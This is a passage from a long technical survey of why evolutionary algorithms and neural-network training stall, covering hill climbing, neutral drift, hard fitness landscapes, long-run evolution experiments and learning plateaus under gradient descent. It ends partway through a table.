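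A simple hill climber beat a genetic algorithm on a Royal Road function, even though these functions were expected to be easy for genetic algorithms because recombination could combine finished blocks from different parents. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, attributes this earlier result partly to hitchhiking. When a string with a new block takes over the population, its wrong bits elsewhere spread with it and displace useful material in other strings. An idealised genetic algorithm without this problem was significantly faster than the hill climber. Premature convergence can therefore occur during a neutral epoch and lengthen it.

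Neutral stretches are usually much easier to leave than local optima. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's model, with a population of 250 and ten-bit strings, the population drifted off a peak when the peak's fitness advantage was below about 6%. Populations escaped by neutral drift orders of magnitude faster than by crossing valleys of lower fitness. If both routes exist, a stalled population will most likely leave by the neutral one.

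### A single peak that takes too long to climb

Even a landscape with one peak and no neutral stretches can take impractically long to climb. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (*Genetics*, 2019), Kaznatcheev calls a landscape hard if finding a local optimum takes an infeasible number of steps. On a hard landscape, a population can keep improving for any realistic length of time without reaching a peak, whereas in the usual picture it reaches a nearby peak quickly and may then be stuck there.

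A small example shows how this is possible. Give each three-bit string a fitness from 0 to 7 according to its place in this sequence:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each string differs from the next by one bit, so a climber can go uphill through all eight. The peak, 100, is only one flip from the starting string. Whether flipping a bit helps depends on the bits before it, so the climber sets the last bit to 1 and back to 0 twice on the long route. For n bits, this route has 2^n − 1 steps, so its length roughly doubles with each added bit and reaches 1,048,575 steps at 20 bits. This is a form of the Klee–Minty cube, a classic example from linear programming.

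A greedy climber, which always takes the largest available gain, would go straight to the peak here. Only a climber that preferred small gains would take the long way. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes other single-peaked landscapes that theorists have built, on which greedy climbing, random uphill steps and several other rules take a long route. All of these landscapes have a route to the peak with no more steps than there are bits, but the climber cannot recognise it.

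In the construction from *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025), the bits form blocks of six. The first four steps in a block bring large gains, but the fifth brings a smaller gain than those available in the blocks below. A greedy climber therefore leaves the block and works through the lower blocks, where the same thing happens. The starting string and the peak differ in only five bits, yet the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

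Kaznatcheev has a stronger result for rugged landscapes. His earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), showed that some NK landscapes contain starting points from which every uphill path to a local optimum is exponentially long. If a standard but unproven assumption of computer science is true, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local optimum on every NK landscape with K = 2, even if it sometimes accepts a change that lowers fitness.

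These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist but don't show how common they are. A landscape can also be hard for one method and easy for another. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez identify a large class of single-peaked landscapes on which random uphill steps and several other methods are fast. Greedy climbing takes exponentially long on some of them. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) shows that both greedy and random climbing are efficient if a small set of bits takes part in every interaction. If the size of that set is fixed, the time greedy climbing takes grows in proportion to the length of the string, and the time random climbing takes grows in proportion to the square of the length.

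However, sparse interactions alone don't guarantee that a landscape is easy to climb. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes sparse landscapes on which every uphill route is exponentially long. Nobody has shown whether the landscapes of evolved robots or digital organisms are easy or hard to climb, although Kaznatcheev proposes biological candidates for hard landscapes, from single genes to complex organisms.

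Kaznatcheev's theory also predicts that on a hard landscape, the advantage of the available mutations must shrink as a power law rather than exponentially. In long-term evolution experiments, this pattern has been associated with fitness growing without bound. He calls this open-ended evolution on a finite landscape, but here the term means only that fitness keeps rising, which doesn't require new kinds of organism.

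### Telling the causes apart

The shape of the best-so-far curve is rarely enough to identify the cause of a stall, because several of these mechanisms produce an early rise followed by a long flat stretch, and averaging over runs hides the jumps. Examining or changing the stalled population is more informative.

| Cause | Typical curve in one run | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
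| Blind sampling | New bests arrive at a rate of 1/n | Offspring of good solutions score no better than random solutions |
| Fewer improvements left | Remaining error falls exponentially, as on OneMax | Some single changes still help, and their number falls with the error |
| Local optimum | A few quick gains, then flat; runs end at different heights | No single change improves the best solution |
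| Valley crossing | Flat for a very variable time, then a jump | The best string stays the same; more mutation shortens the wait sharply |
| Premature convergence | Early gains, then flat at a height that depends on the starting population | The members are nearly identical; adding variety restarts progress |
| Neutral epochs | A staircase, often with longer steps later | The genes keep changing while the score stays the same |
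| Hard landscape | Small gains continue, shrinking as a power law | Single changes keep helping, and the same bits flip back and forth many times |

Changing the mutation rate helps measure a valley's width. If crossing needs three changes at once, doubling a low mutation rate makes the crossing about eight times as likely, whereas finding the last wrong bit on OneMax becomes at most twice as likely. Repeated runs from the same stalled population also help, because if the population has to cross a valley, its chance of escape stays roughly constant from one generation to the next, and the standard deviation of the waiting times is then about equal to their mean.

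Checking for a local optimum takes little computation if the solution is a short string. A 100-bit string has 100 neighbours at one change, 4,950 at two and 161,700 at three, so a program can test them all and settle the question Zhou raised about stalled searches. If the solution can vary continuously, as a robot's design or a network's weights can, the program can only sample the neighbours and may miss the few changes that would improve it.

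More than one row of the table can apply to the same run. A prematurely converged population usually sits at or near a local optimum, so researchers can't tell whether lost variety caused the stall just by finding that no single change helps. They have to restore the variety and see whether the curve starts to rise again.

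## Experiments on evolving populations

One way to test an explanation for a stall is to remove the suspected cause and run the search again. Four well-known experiments, published between 1990 and 2018, did this by changing how selection judged the candidates. Such a change usually also affects how much variety the population keeps and where the computing time goes. A better result therefore doesn't prove the explanation, and the comparison runs matter as much as the successful ones.

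### Test cases that evolve

Daniel Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, evolved sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The smallest known network, a human design from 1969, used 60.

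A network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers, but testing every network on all of them would have taken too long, so Hillis scored each network on a sample. The best network evolved this way needed 65 comparisons. He then let the test cases evolve too, as "parasites", small sets of inputs that scored well when the network tested on them sorted them wrongly. The best network then needed 61 comparisons. All his networks began with the same 32 comparisons, taken from the best human designs, so the evolved part fell from 33 comparisons to 29.

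Hillis gave two reasons for the improvement. When many networks share a weakness, inputs that exploit it become more common, which keeps the population from settling at a local optimum. Evolving the test cases also reduces the time spent on inputs that nearly every network already sorts. This second effect would speed up the search even if no local optimum existed, and comparing the best networks can't separate the two effects. Still, the experiment suggests that easy tests contributed to the stall at 65.

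### Protecting newcomers from older competitors

Hornby tested his age-layered method on a spacecraft antenna, a variant of one he had helped evolve for a NASA mission. Each genotype was a list of instructions for bending a wire, and fitness was a penalty, so lower scores were better. An antenna's age was the number of generations its oldest genetic material had been evolving. The population had ten layers of 100 antennas each, with an age limit on every layer but the last. Antennas bred only within their own layer or with the next younger one, and new random antennas replaced the youngest layer every 20 generations.

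After 100,000 evaluations, a typical run length at the time, the age-layered method was no better than a standard evolutionary algorithm, and progress seemed to be levelling off. Hornby continued to 10 million evaluations. The standard algorithm ended at an average of 153.1 over 20 trials, and the age-layered method at 28.7. Few researchers in 2006 could have run such a test routinely, because each simulation took several seconds. At three seconds each, one trial would have taken a single processor nearly a year.

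The most useful comparison was with an algorithm that added random antennas as regularly as the age-layered one but grouped antennas by fitness instead of age. It ended at 148.0, not significantly different from the standard algorithm's result. In the run that Hornby plotted, the best antennas above the lowest layer all descended from the initial population rather than from later additions. Adding random antennas had little effect if older, fitter ones could eliminate them at once. In one age-layered run, by contrast, a new best design had an ancestor generated at random only 31 generations earlier.

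This is good evidence that the standard runs had converged prematurely, at least on this antenna.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley blamed the stall on the score used for selection. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Ordinary selection rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, measured in a straight line through the walls, so a robot in a dead end beside the exit scored higher than one halfway along the correct route. Their alternative, novelty search, rewarded robots for ending far from where other robots had ended, regardless of the exit.

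On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, ordinary selection in 3, and random selection in 4, so the distance score was about as useful as no guidance. Both methods always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Walkers evolved by novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when selection rewarded distance directly.

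The scoring therefore caused the stall on the hard maze. But a closed maze has few places for a robot to end up, so a search that keeps visiting new ones will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score as novel by moving into the empty space outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze.

### Giving new bodies time to adapt

The earlier soft-robot experiments, in which bodies settled long before controllers, suggested that selection was rejecting new bodies before a controller could adapt to them. In *Scalable co-optimization of morphology and control in embodied machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy. They recorded how many generations had passed since a mutation last changed each robot's body, and removed a robot only if another travelled further and had a more recently changed body. A clumsy new body could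 therefore survive for a while, because it competed with others that had had no more time to adapt.

They ran 30 trials of 5,000 generations per method, with robots of up to 125 cells.

| What the method protected | Average distance at generation 5,000 (in cell widths) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 |
| New controllers | 22.0 |
| New bodies | 32.0 |

Protecting new controllers relaxed selection in the same way but didn't perform significantly better than no protection, so extra variety alone is unlikely to explain the benefit of protecting new bodies. As the proposed explanation predicts, some new bodies started out worse than their parents and later overtook them. This happened about 77 times per run on average with body protection and 1.4 times without protection.

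Progress still slowed. The robots with protected bodies reached 25.9 cell widths in the first 1,000 generations, then gained another 6.0 by generation 5,000. The unprotected robots gained 0.7 between generations 1,000 and 5,000. At least five of the ten best protected runs ended with the same body, with one leg at the front and one at the back. This may be the best body available, or a better local optimum where the runs stalled again.

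The method needed adjusting for robots of up to 1,000 cells, because a mutation to a few cells hardly alters the body but still resets its age. Cheney and colleagues tried seven thresholds and got the best results by resetting the age only when more than 20% of the cells changed. The paper gives two different averages for protection without a threshold, 60.7 and 43.3. Both are well above the 32.6 for unprotected robots, but the size of the benefit at this resolution is uncertain. In a harder version with neural-network controllers, robots travelled 31.3 cell widths with the threshold, 17.2 with protection but no threshold, and 13.9 with no protection.

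### Several short runs or one long one

A simpler response to a stall is to start again from a new random population. In *When Short Runs Beat Long Runs* (2001), Sean Luke worked out when this gives better results than continuing the same run. If F(x) is the probability that a short run ends with a score of x or less, the probability that the best score from m independent short runs is x or less is F(x)^m. A researcher can therefore record a set of runs once, calculate the expected best score from many short runs, and compare it with the expected score from one long run with the same total number of generations.

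If a short run succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of 100 short runs will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A single run 100 times as long would have to succeed 99.4% of the time to do as well. Luke applied the method to three problems in genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs. In two of them, he found a run length beyond which it made no sense to plan a longer run.

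The long runs may still have been improving, since this result only requires them to have improved more slowly than the expected best of several fresh attempts.

In his antenna experiments, Hornby also divided one trial's 10 million evaluations among 100 separate runs of the standard algorithm and kept the best antenna. The average penalty was 47.6, less than a third of the 153.1 from one long run. The standard algorithm could therefore find much better antennas than those its long runs stalled on, and starting again with a new population used computing time better than running more generations. The age-layered method did better still, possibly because it could combine new material with old designs, whereas a restart discards them.

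### Bacteria that kept improving

Much of the work on continuing runs after they seem to have finished goes back to an experiment on living bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor. *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018) describes how, each day, researchers transfer about 5 million of a population's 500 million cells to fresh medium, where they multiply a hundredfold. That takes about 6.6 generations, so 10,000 generations take a little over four years. They also freeze samples at regular intervals, so that they can later revive old bacteria and measure how fast their descendants grow in direct competition with them.

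Nearly two-thirds of the bacteria's gain in fitness over the first 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000, according to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014). The usual explanation is diminishing returns, meaning that a beneficial mutation helps less when the bacterium carrying it is already fit.

In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two descriptions of this slowdown: a rectangular hyperbola, which has an asymptote, and a power law, which rises without limit. The power law fitted better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later measurements well, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low.

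As a rough calculation, suppose fitness relative to the ancestor is 1.65 at generation 50,000, and two-thirds of the gain came by generation 5,000. A hyperbola through these points never exceeds about 1.69, while a power law reaches about 1.9 by generation 500,000 and continues to rise. Reaching that generation would take around two centuries of daily transfers, so no one will soon observe the difference directly.

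The better fit doesn't prove that bacterial fitness has no limit, since a power law can describe 50,000 generations well and fail later.

### Swarms that took 20,000 generations

*Evolution isn't over until you click stop* (Olson, 2013) describes a similar discovery in software. Olson evolved simulated prey to see which kinds of predator attack would make them swarm. After 1,200 generations, his usual run length, prey that faced random attacks showed no significant change. He was ready to conclude that random attacks didn't favour swarming when one of Lenski's colleagues asked whether he had run the simulation for long enough.

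Random attacks selected for swarming, but very weakly. At 2,000 generations there was a small but significant increase in swarming. By 10,000, the stretch that had seemed flat was clearly the start of a slow climb. The prey were visibly swarming by about 20,000 generations, which was roughly 20 times as long as it took under the other two kinds of attack.

Olson's prey made no fast early gains, so this was a slow start rather than a stall. But it does show a weakness of restarts, because a researcher could run the first 1,200 generations any number of times and miss a behaviour that needs thousands of generations of weak selection.

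### The Avida continuations

Wiser and colleagues tested the two formulas from the bacterial study on Avida, the artificial world of self-copying programs. An organism could earn extra processor time, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of 77 logic tasks. It could earn the reward for each task up to ten times. A new task could double fitness immediately, and a mutation that put a task inside a loop could multiply fitness by up to 2^10, or 1,024.

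Ten populations evolved from the same ancestor for 200,000 generations, and the researchers recorded fitness every 20 generations. Because fitness grew so much, they fitted the curves to its base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings. The hyperbola fitted better in all ten cases. Its advantage on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure of fit, was between 3,150 and 17,224 points, where a difference above 10 normally counts as very strong evidence. These margins are probably exaggerated, because the method treats the roughly 10,000 measurements from each run as independent, although fitness often barely changed from one to the next. Even so, a researcher with only these data would reasonably have concluded that each population was approaching a limit.

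The researchers then started ten new populations from the most common genotype at the end of each run. These 100 continuations lasted another 200,000 generations. The table lists the ten original populations in order of predicted asymptote, with all fitness values in doublings.

| Predicted asymptote | Highest fitness in ten continuations | Difference | Continuations above the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
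| 47.2 | 56.2 | +9.0 | 4 |
| 48.0 | 45.2 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 48.5 | 73.0 | +24.5 | 6 |
| 52.5 | 46.4 | −6.1 | 0 |
| 53.2 | 59.0 | +5.8 | 3 |
| 68.6 | 70.4 | +1.8 | 2 |
| 72.0 | 74.5 | +2.5 | 2 |
| 75.7 | 74.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 82.6 | 75.3 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 97.0 | 74.5 | −22.5 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 100 continuations exceeded the predicted asymptote, and they came from five of the ten ancestors. The largest excess was 24.5 doublings, a factor of about 24 million.

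Wiser and colleagues conclude that the limits were an illusion. An asymptote is supposed to hold forever, so one continued run that rises above it refutes it, but staying below it for another 200,000 generations doesn't confirm it. They also argue that because all ten populations descended from one ancestor through organisms that could survive and reproduce, a chain of such organisms connects any two populations. At most one of the ten different asymptotes could then be a real limit for all of them. This argument is valid but weaker in practice than it sounds, because the chain may include organisms so unfit that a population under selection would almost never follow it.

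The bounded curve forecast the next 200,000 generations better than their conclusion suggests. Eighty-three continuations stayed below the asymptote. For five ancestors, the continuations consistently did worse than even the bounded curve predicted. For another four, the bounded curve described each ancestor's ten continuations as a group better than the power law did. Only one ancestor produced a substantial share of continuations above the power law's prediction, so anyone using the power law to plan further runs would usually have overestimated their results.

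The errors also went in both directions. The continuations fell short of the three highest predicted asymptotes but exceeded three of the five lowest. This would be expected if early luck influenced the fit, with large early gains making the predicted curve too high and a long stretch without a new task making it too low.

The population with a predicted asymptote of 48.5 is the clearest example. It had made only modest gains from generation 80,000 to 200,000, and its fitness was just under 40 doublings when the first phase ended. Soon after the continuations began, one rose above 60 in a few rapid steps. Others took longer but eventually passed it. Four of the ten looked flat for the whole second phase, and their changes in fitness ranged from a fall of less than 2% to a rise of more than 35%. All ten had started from the same genotype, so examining the stalled organism would not have been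 enough to tell whether its descendants would soon improve.

The changes that looked flat were not all trivial. A 35% gain is more than half of what Lenski's bacteria achieved in 50,000 generations, but it is less than half a doubling on a plot that covers dozens of doublings. The organisms could therefore continue to become more efficient at copying themselves between the rare jumps without anyone noticing.

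Each new population in the second phase started from a single genotype, without whatever variety the old one had, so the second phase did not exactly continue the first. It's hard to know whether this made further progress less likely. Even so, the fitted ceiling was wrong for five of the ten populations. But doubling the length of a run usually brought a smaller gain than expected from the fitted curves, with a small chance of an enormous one.

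### A million generations of genetic programming

Lenski's experiment also inspired William Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf to run genetic programming for far longer than usual. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019), they evolved formulas to match the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. Each program was a tree of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and each child was a copy of one parent with a random branch from the other. The score was the average error, and only memory limited the size of the trees.

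With populations of 4,000, all ten runs found good approximations and continued to improve. Each run set between 389 and 3,583 new records before its trees reached the limit of 15 million nodes in under 10,000 generations. With populations of 500, the six runs lasted between about 24,000 and 112,000 generations and set hundreds or thousands of records, but two never came close to solving the problem. In the longest of these runs, the last improvement came at generation 108,763, 2,819 generations before the end.

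The number of records is a poor guide to the size of the gains. An error measured in floating-point numbers can shrink by tiny amounts almost indefinitely, and most of these improvements were increasingly small. On an earlier logic problem with only 65 possible scores, populations usually found a best possible answer quickly and kept it for thousands of generations. Whether a population shows "continual innovation" or has finished the task may therefore depend partly on how small an improvement the score can measure.

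Langdon and Banzhaf reduced the population to 48 so that they could run for longer. Four of the eleven runs reached a million generations, and those four set only 3, 7, 8 and 11 records. One of the four did not improve after generation 19. Its best program ignored the input and always returned about 0.077, a middling value that kept the average error low. Programs that matched more of the 48 points had appeared earlier, but they were so wrong elsewhere that selection removed them.

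An experiment is unlikely to come closer to a permanent stall than this, but the problem itself did not impose the limit. A population of 48 evaluates 48 million programs in a million generations, whereas the populations of 4,000 evaluated fewer than 40 million each and all came close to the target. For this task, a larger population was a far better use of the same number of evaluations than a longer run.

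Looking only at the longest runs of 48 can also be misleading, because the length of a run may have depended partly on whether it had stalled. Seven runs stopped early because their trees filled the computer's memory, including all four that improved hundreds or thousands of times. One of these four set 2,921 records in 757,830 generations, the last at generation 752,071. The largest trees in these four runs had between 160 million and 397 million nodes. Of the runs that reached a million generations, one settled on a five-node tree and two never grew a tree of more than 64 million nodes, but the other reached 191 million.

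### Changes that never reach the output

The successful runs still slowed down, and Langdon (2021), in *Evolving Open Complexity*, attributes this to information loss. Most of a large tree's branches are far from its root, which produces the output. A change deep in the tree has to pass through a long chain of operations to reach the root, and each operation can lose information about the change. For example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives the same result for 100,000,000 + 2 and 100,000,000 + 3, because it stores numbers that large only to the nearest 8. If a mutation changes the 2 to a 3, nothing above that addition is affected.

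As trees grow, more and more changes leave the output the same. Selection can't favour these changes, so improvements become rarer even if the program is still far from perfect. A randomly shaped tree with 400 million nodes has a depth of about 50,000. Langdon suggests building large evolved systems from many small programs, so that most mutations are within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that tests them. He illustrates such a structure with 1,300 small programs, but doesn't test whether it continues to improve for longer than one deep tree.

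In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) evolved programs of more than two billion instructions and again saw improvement continue, though the depth of the trees limited it. More recent experiments replaced trees with linear programs, which execute a list of instructions in order. In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved such programs to predict a chaotic series of numbers. He typically found hundreds of improvements in the later stages of runs of up to 100,000 generations.

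In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) found on the same task that long, fit programs resisted mutation, as his theory predicts, but that almost all their instructions lost no information. These instructions mostly moved it between the program's storage locations. Steady loss at every step therefore does not fully explain why large programs resist change, although a few lossy instructions among millions could still be enough to hide a mutation.

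### Replaying a run from saved points

Restarting a population from samples saved at different times can show when its later success became likely, which continuing a stalled run cannot. Biologists developed this method after one of Lenski's 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Citrate had been in the medium throughout, but the population had gone more than 30,000 generations without being able to feed on it. When researchers revived frozen samples and let them evolve again, those from later in the population's history were more likely to produce the new trait, because earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve.

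*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) adapts the method for evolutionary computing. The researcher saves the population at several points, restarts many copies from each with different random numbers, and counts how many succeed. If 5 of 50 copies succeed from generation 300 and 30 of 50 from generation 400, something in those 100 generations made success much more likely. Replays from points in between can then narrow down when it happened. Each copy runs until the same final generation as the original, so the total amount of evolution is the same for every starting point.

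In their example, a population of evolving programs became more likely to solve its problem at times when its fitness had not risen. Useful change can therefore occur while fitness is flat, as the theory of neutral drift would suggest. The chance of success can also fall as a population evolves, so a longer history is not always an advantage. The method takes a lot of computation, and it is informative only when success is rare, because there is no rise in the chance of success to explain if every copy from the initial population succeeds.

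The Avida continuations in effect replayed each run from one point. Six of the ten copies started from the ancestor with a predicted asymptote of 48.5 passed that value, which suggests that the population was well placed to improve when the first phase ended. Replays from generation 80,000 could show whether the long flat stretch that followed helped the population make those gains, or whether the population could have made them just as easily when the stretch began.

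## Theory of neural-network training: fast and slow parts of a task

Learning curves under gradient descent often flatten much as those of genetic algorithms do, even though gradient descent has no population that could lose variety. One reason is that a single learning rate applies to every part of the task, and a rate that suits one part can be far too low for another.

### Steep and shallow directions

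Suppose a network has just two weights, x and y, and its loss is

L = ½(x² + 0.01y²)

The curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 in the x direction and 0.01 in the y direction. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. Both weights start at 1.

| Steps | Loss from x | Loss from y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
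| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.0050 | 0.5050 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | 0.0068 |
| 73 | 0.0000 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

The first four steps remove about 98.7% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from y, and that part halves about every 69 steps, even though there is no obstacle in either direction.

Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because above 2 each step lands farther from the minimum in the steep direction than it started, and the loss grows. A constant rate of about 1.98 gives the fastest long-run progress, halving the loss every 17 steps. But at that rate x swings back and forth across its minimum, so the first four steps remove only 15% of the loss. The higher rate takes about 154 steps to overtake the lower one. Anyone who chose the learning rate by watching the first few steps would pick one that does badly later.

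With more weights, the loss near a minimum is a sum of many such exponentials, each shrinking at a rate that depends on the loss's curvature in one direction. Cao, Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for neural-network training in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019). In their result, each direction corresponds to a pattern in the function that the network computes, not to an individual weight. How fast the network learns each pattern depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another.

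### Deep linear networks

In the two-weight example, training is slow at the end but not at the start. In networks with several layers, it can be slow at both, even without nonlinear steps. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another. It learns differently from a single matrix, although it can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the task into independent components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength s. For each component, training has to raise the product u = ab to s, where a is the weight into the hidden layer and b is the weight out of it. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients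 are tiny, although the error is at its largest. If a and b start out equal, u follows the equation

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The solution is an S-curve that reaches half its final height at time (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1), where u₀ is the starting value. Strong components therefore come first.

Suppose a task has two components, with strengths 1 and 0.1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. With τ = 1, the strong component is half learned at time 3.5 and the weak one at time 23. Because the error is squared, the weak component accounts for only about 1% of it at the start. By time 6 about 99% of the error has gone, and the error curve then looks flat for a long time before a small final drop. If u starts at one millionth instead, the halfway times become 6.9 and 58, but each rise, once under way, takes as long as before.

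These stalls always end, unless the weights start at exactly the wrong values. The gradient is zero only at the best solution and at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. But a network can never learn more components than it has hidden units, so one with ten hidden units learns only the ten strongest.

The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and a special choice of starting weights. Saxe and his co-authors tested it on 32 items, each with 1,000 features, that formed broad groups divided into narrower ones. It gave a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. According to the 2023 review *Neural networks*, simplified linear networks of this kind can also reproduce the learning dynamics of some recent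 methods that train without labels.

### Smooth functions before fine detail

The order of learning depends on smoothness as well as strength. Neural networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a pattern called spectral bias. In experiments from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on a sum of ten waves of different frequencies fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. High frequencies were also much more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which suggests that many weights must be precisely coordinated to produce them.

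For wide two-layer networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn, and the learning curve looks almost flat while the network fits it. The paper also shows that without bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input, these networks cannot represent certain odd-frequency functions, including some simple ones, however long they train.

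Most early evidence came from theory and simplified tasks. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) then measured the tendency to learn fine detail late in modern image classifiers. Changes to training that improved accuracy on small photographs tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. Learning fine detail late can therefore be useful, because a network that fits the smooth part of the data first may never need to fit the noise.

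*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that spectral bias also occurs with quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature and adjust their steps accordingly, so the bias does not seem to come only from plain gradient descent. Quasi-Newton methods would largely solve the two-weight problem above. Unlike neural networks, conventional iterative equation solvers remove fine errors quickly and broad errors slowly.

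### Plateaus from interchangeable hidden units

A plateau can also arise because several hidden units perform the same function. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla analysed a "student" network that learns from examples produced by a fixed "teacher" network. Their solution becomes exact as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose the student and the teacher each have two hidden units. The student's units start out nearly alike, so they receive nearly the same gradient, and both move towards a compromise between the teacher's units. The loss falls quickly because this compromise is much better than random weights. To reduce the loss further, each student unit has to specialise in a different teacher unit. Which teacher unit each one specialises in depends only on the small difference between the student's units, and the loss hardly changes until that difference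 has grown.

Near the compromise, the difference grows by a roughly constant factor per step. In a made-up example, a difference that starts at one millionth and grows by 1% per step takes about 1,390 steps to reach 1. Starting at one thousandth takes half as long. This pattern of growth is why escape is slow and the loss then falls suddenly. Freeman and Saad (1997), in *The Dynamics of On-line Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks*, found the same sequence of symmetry, symmetry-breaking and convergence in another type of network.

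*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gave a more general explanation. If a network with nine hidden units is at a point where its gradient is zero, one unit can be replaced with two identical copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. The resulting ten-unit network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. Because the copies can divide the weight in any proportion, there is a whole line of such points. Training can therefore slow down in the larger network where it would have finished in the smaller one.

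Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, note that people training modern networks seldom see plateaus. This is surprising if this structure is so common. They looked for the reason in the data. In their student–teacher model, the inputs affect the course of learning only through the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances along independent directions.

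When Yoshida and Okada reduced all the variances equally, plateaus became longer but lower, and so less noticeable. The average variance is about 15.9 for a small dataset of iris measurements, where plateaus are obvious, and about 0.112 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits, where there seem to be none. Yoshida and Okada suggest that training on MNIST may include long plateaus at a loss too low to notice. When they kept the average variance constant and made the variances more unequal, plateaus became shorter.

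In a linear model with squared error, unequal variances also create steep and shallow directions. Data that shorten a plateau might therefore lengthen the slow tail that follows. The calculations covered only networks with two hidden units and mostly one or two distinct variances, so it is unclear how far the result applies to large networks.

### Real and effective local minima

Nonlinear networks can have true local optima, as Fukumizu and Amari showed, whereas deep linear networks cannot. These optima are usually called local minima because training reduces a loss. Measuring the curvature of the loss can usually distinguish a local minimum from a saddle, since at a saddle the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. However, a network with billions of weights has too many directions to check one by one.

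Bengio's "effective local minima" include places where the loss could still fall but the training method can barely lower it. In the two-weight example, once the steep part has gone, the loss is 0.0048 and each step lowers it by about 0.00005. If the measured loss varies by 0.001 from one batch of examples to the next, training takes about 23 steps to lower the loss by that amount.

*Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines* reports that plateaus caused by interchangeable units disappear under natural gradient learning, a training method that adjusts each step to the geometry of the functions the network can represent. Plain gradient descent on the same problem can slow down severely, especially when the best solution is close to a point where units duplicate each other.

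### Rare situations and power laws

Progress can also slow because the task itself contains fewer and fewer common things to learn. In Novikov's simplest model, a learner meets one situation per trial and masters it at once. Suppose situation k occurs with probability p. After t trials, the probability that it has never occurred is (1 − p)^t, and the probability that it comes next is p. The chance that the learner fails on the next trial is therefore the sum over all situations of

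p(1 − p)^t

With K equally frequent situations, p = 1/K, and the K identical terms add up to (1 − 1/K)^t, or roughly e^(−t/K). This exponential curve has the same formula as the one for the hill climber on OneMax.

Now suppose that situation k occurs with probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), where β is positive. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare situations together make up a substantial share of the total. After t trials, the learner has probably met the situations with probabilities above 1/t and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary between the two groups is at a rank proportional to t^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of everything beyond rank k is proportional to k^(−β), so the error is proportional to

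t^(−β/(1+β))

This is a power law. The table compares 100 equally frequent situations with a heavy-tailed task for which β = 1.

| Trials | Error, equal frequencies | Error, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 60% |
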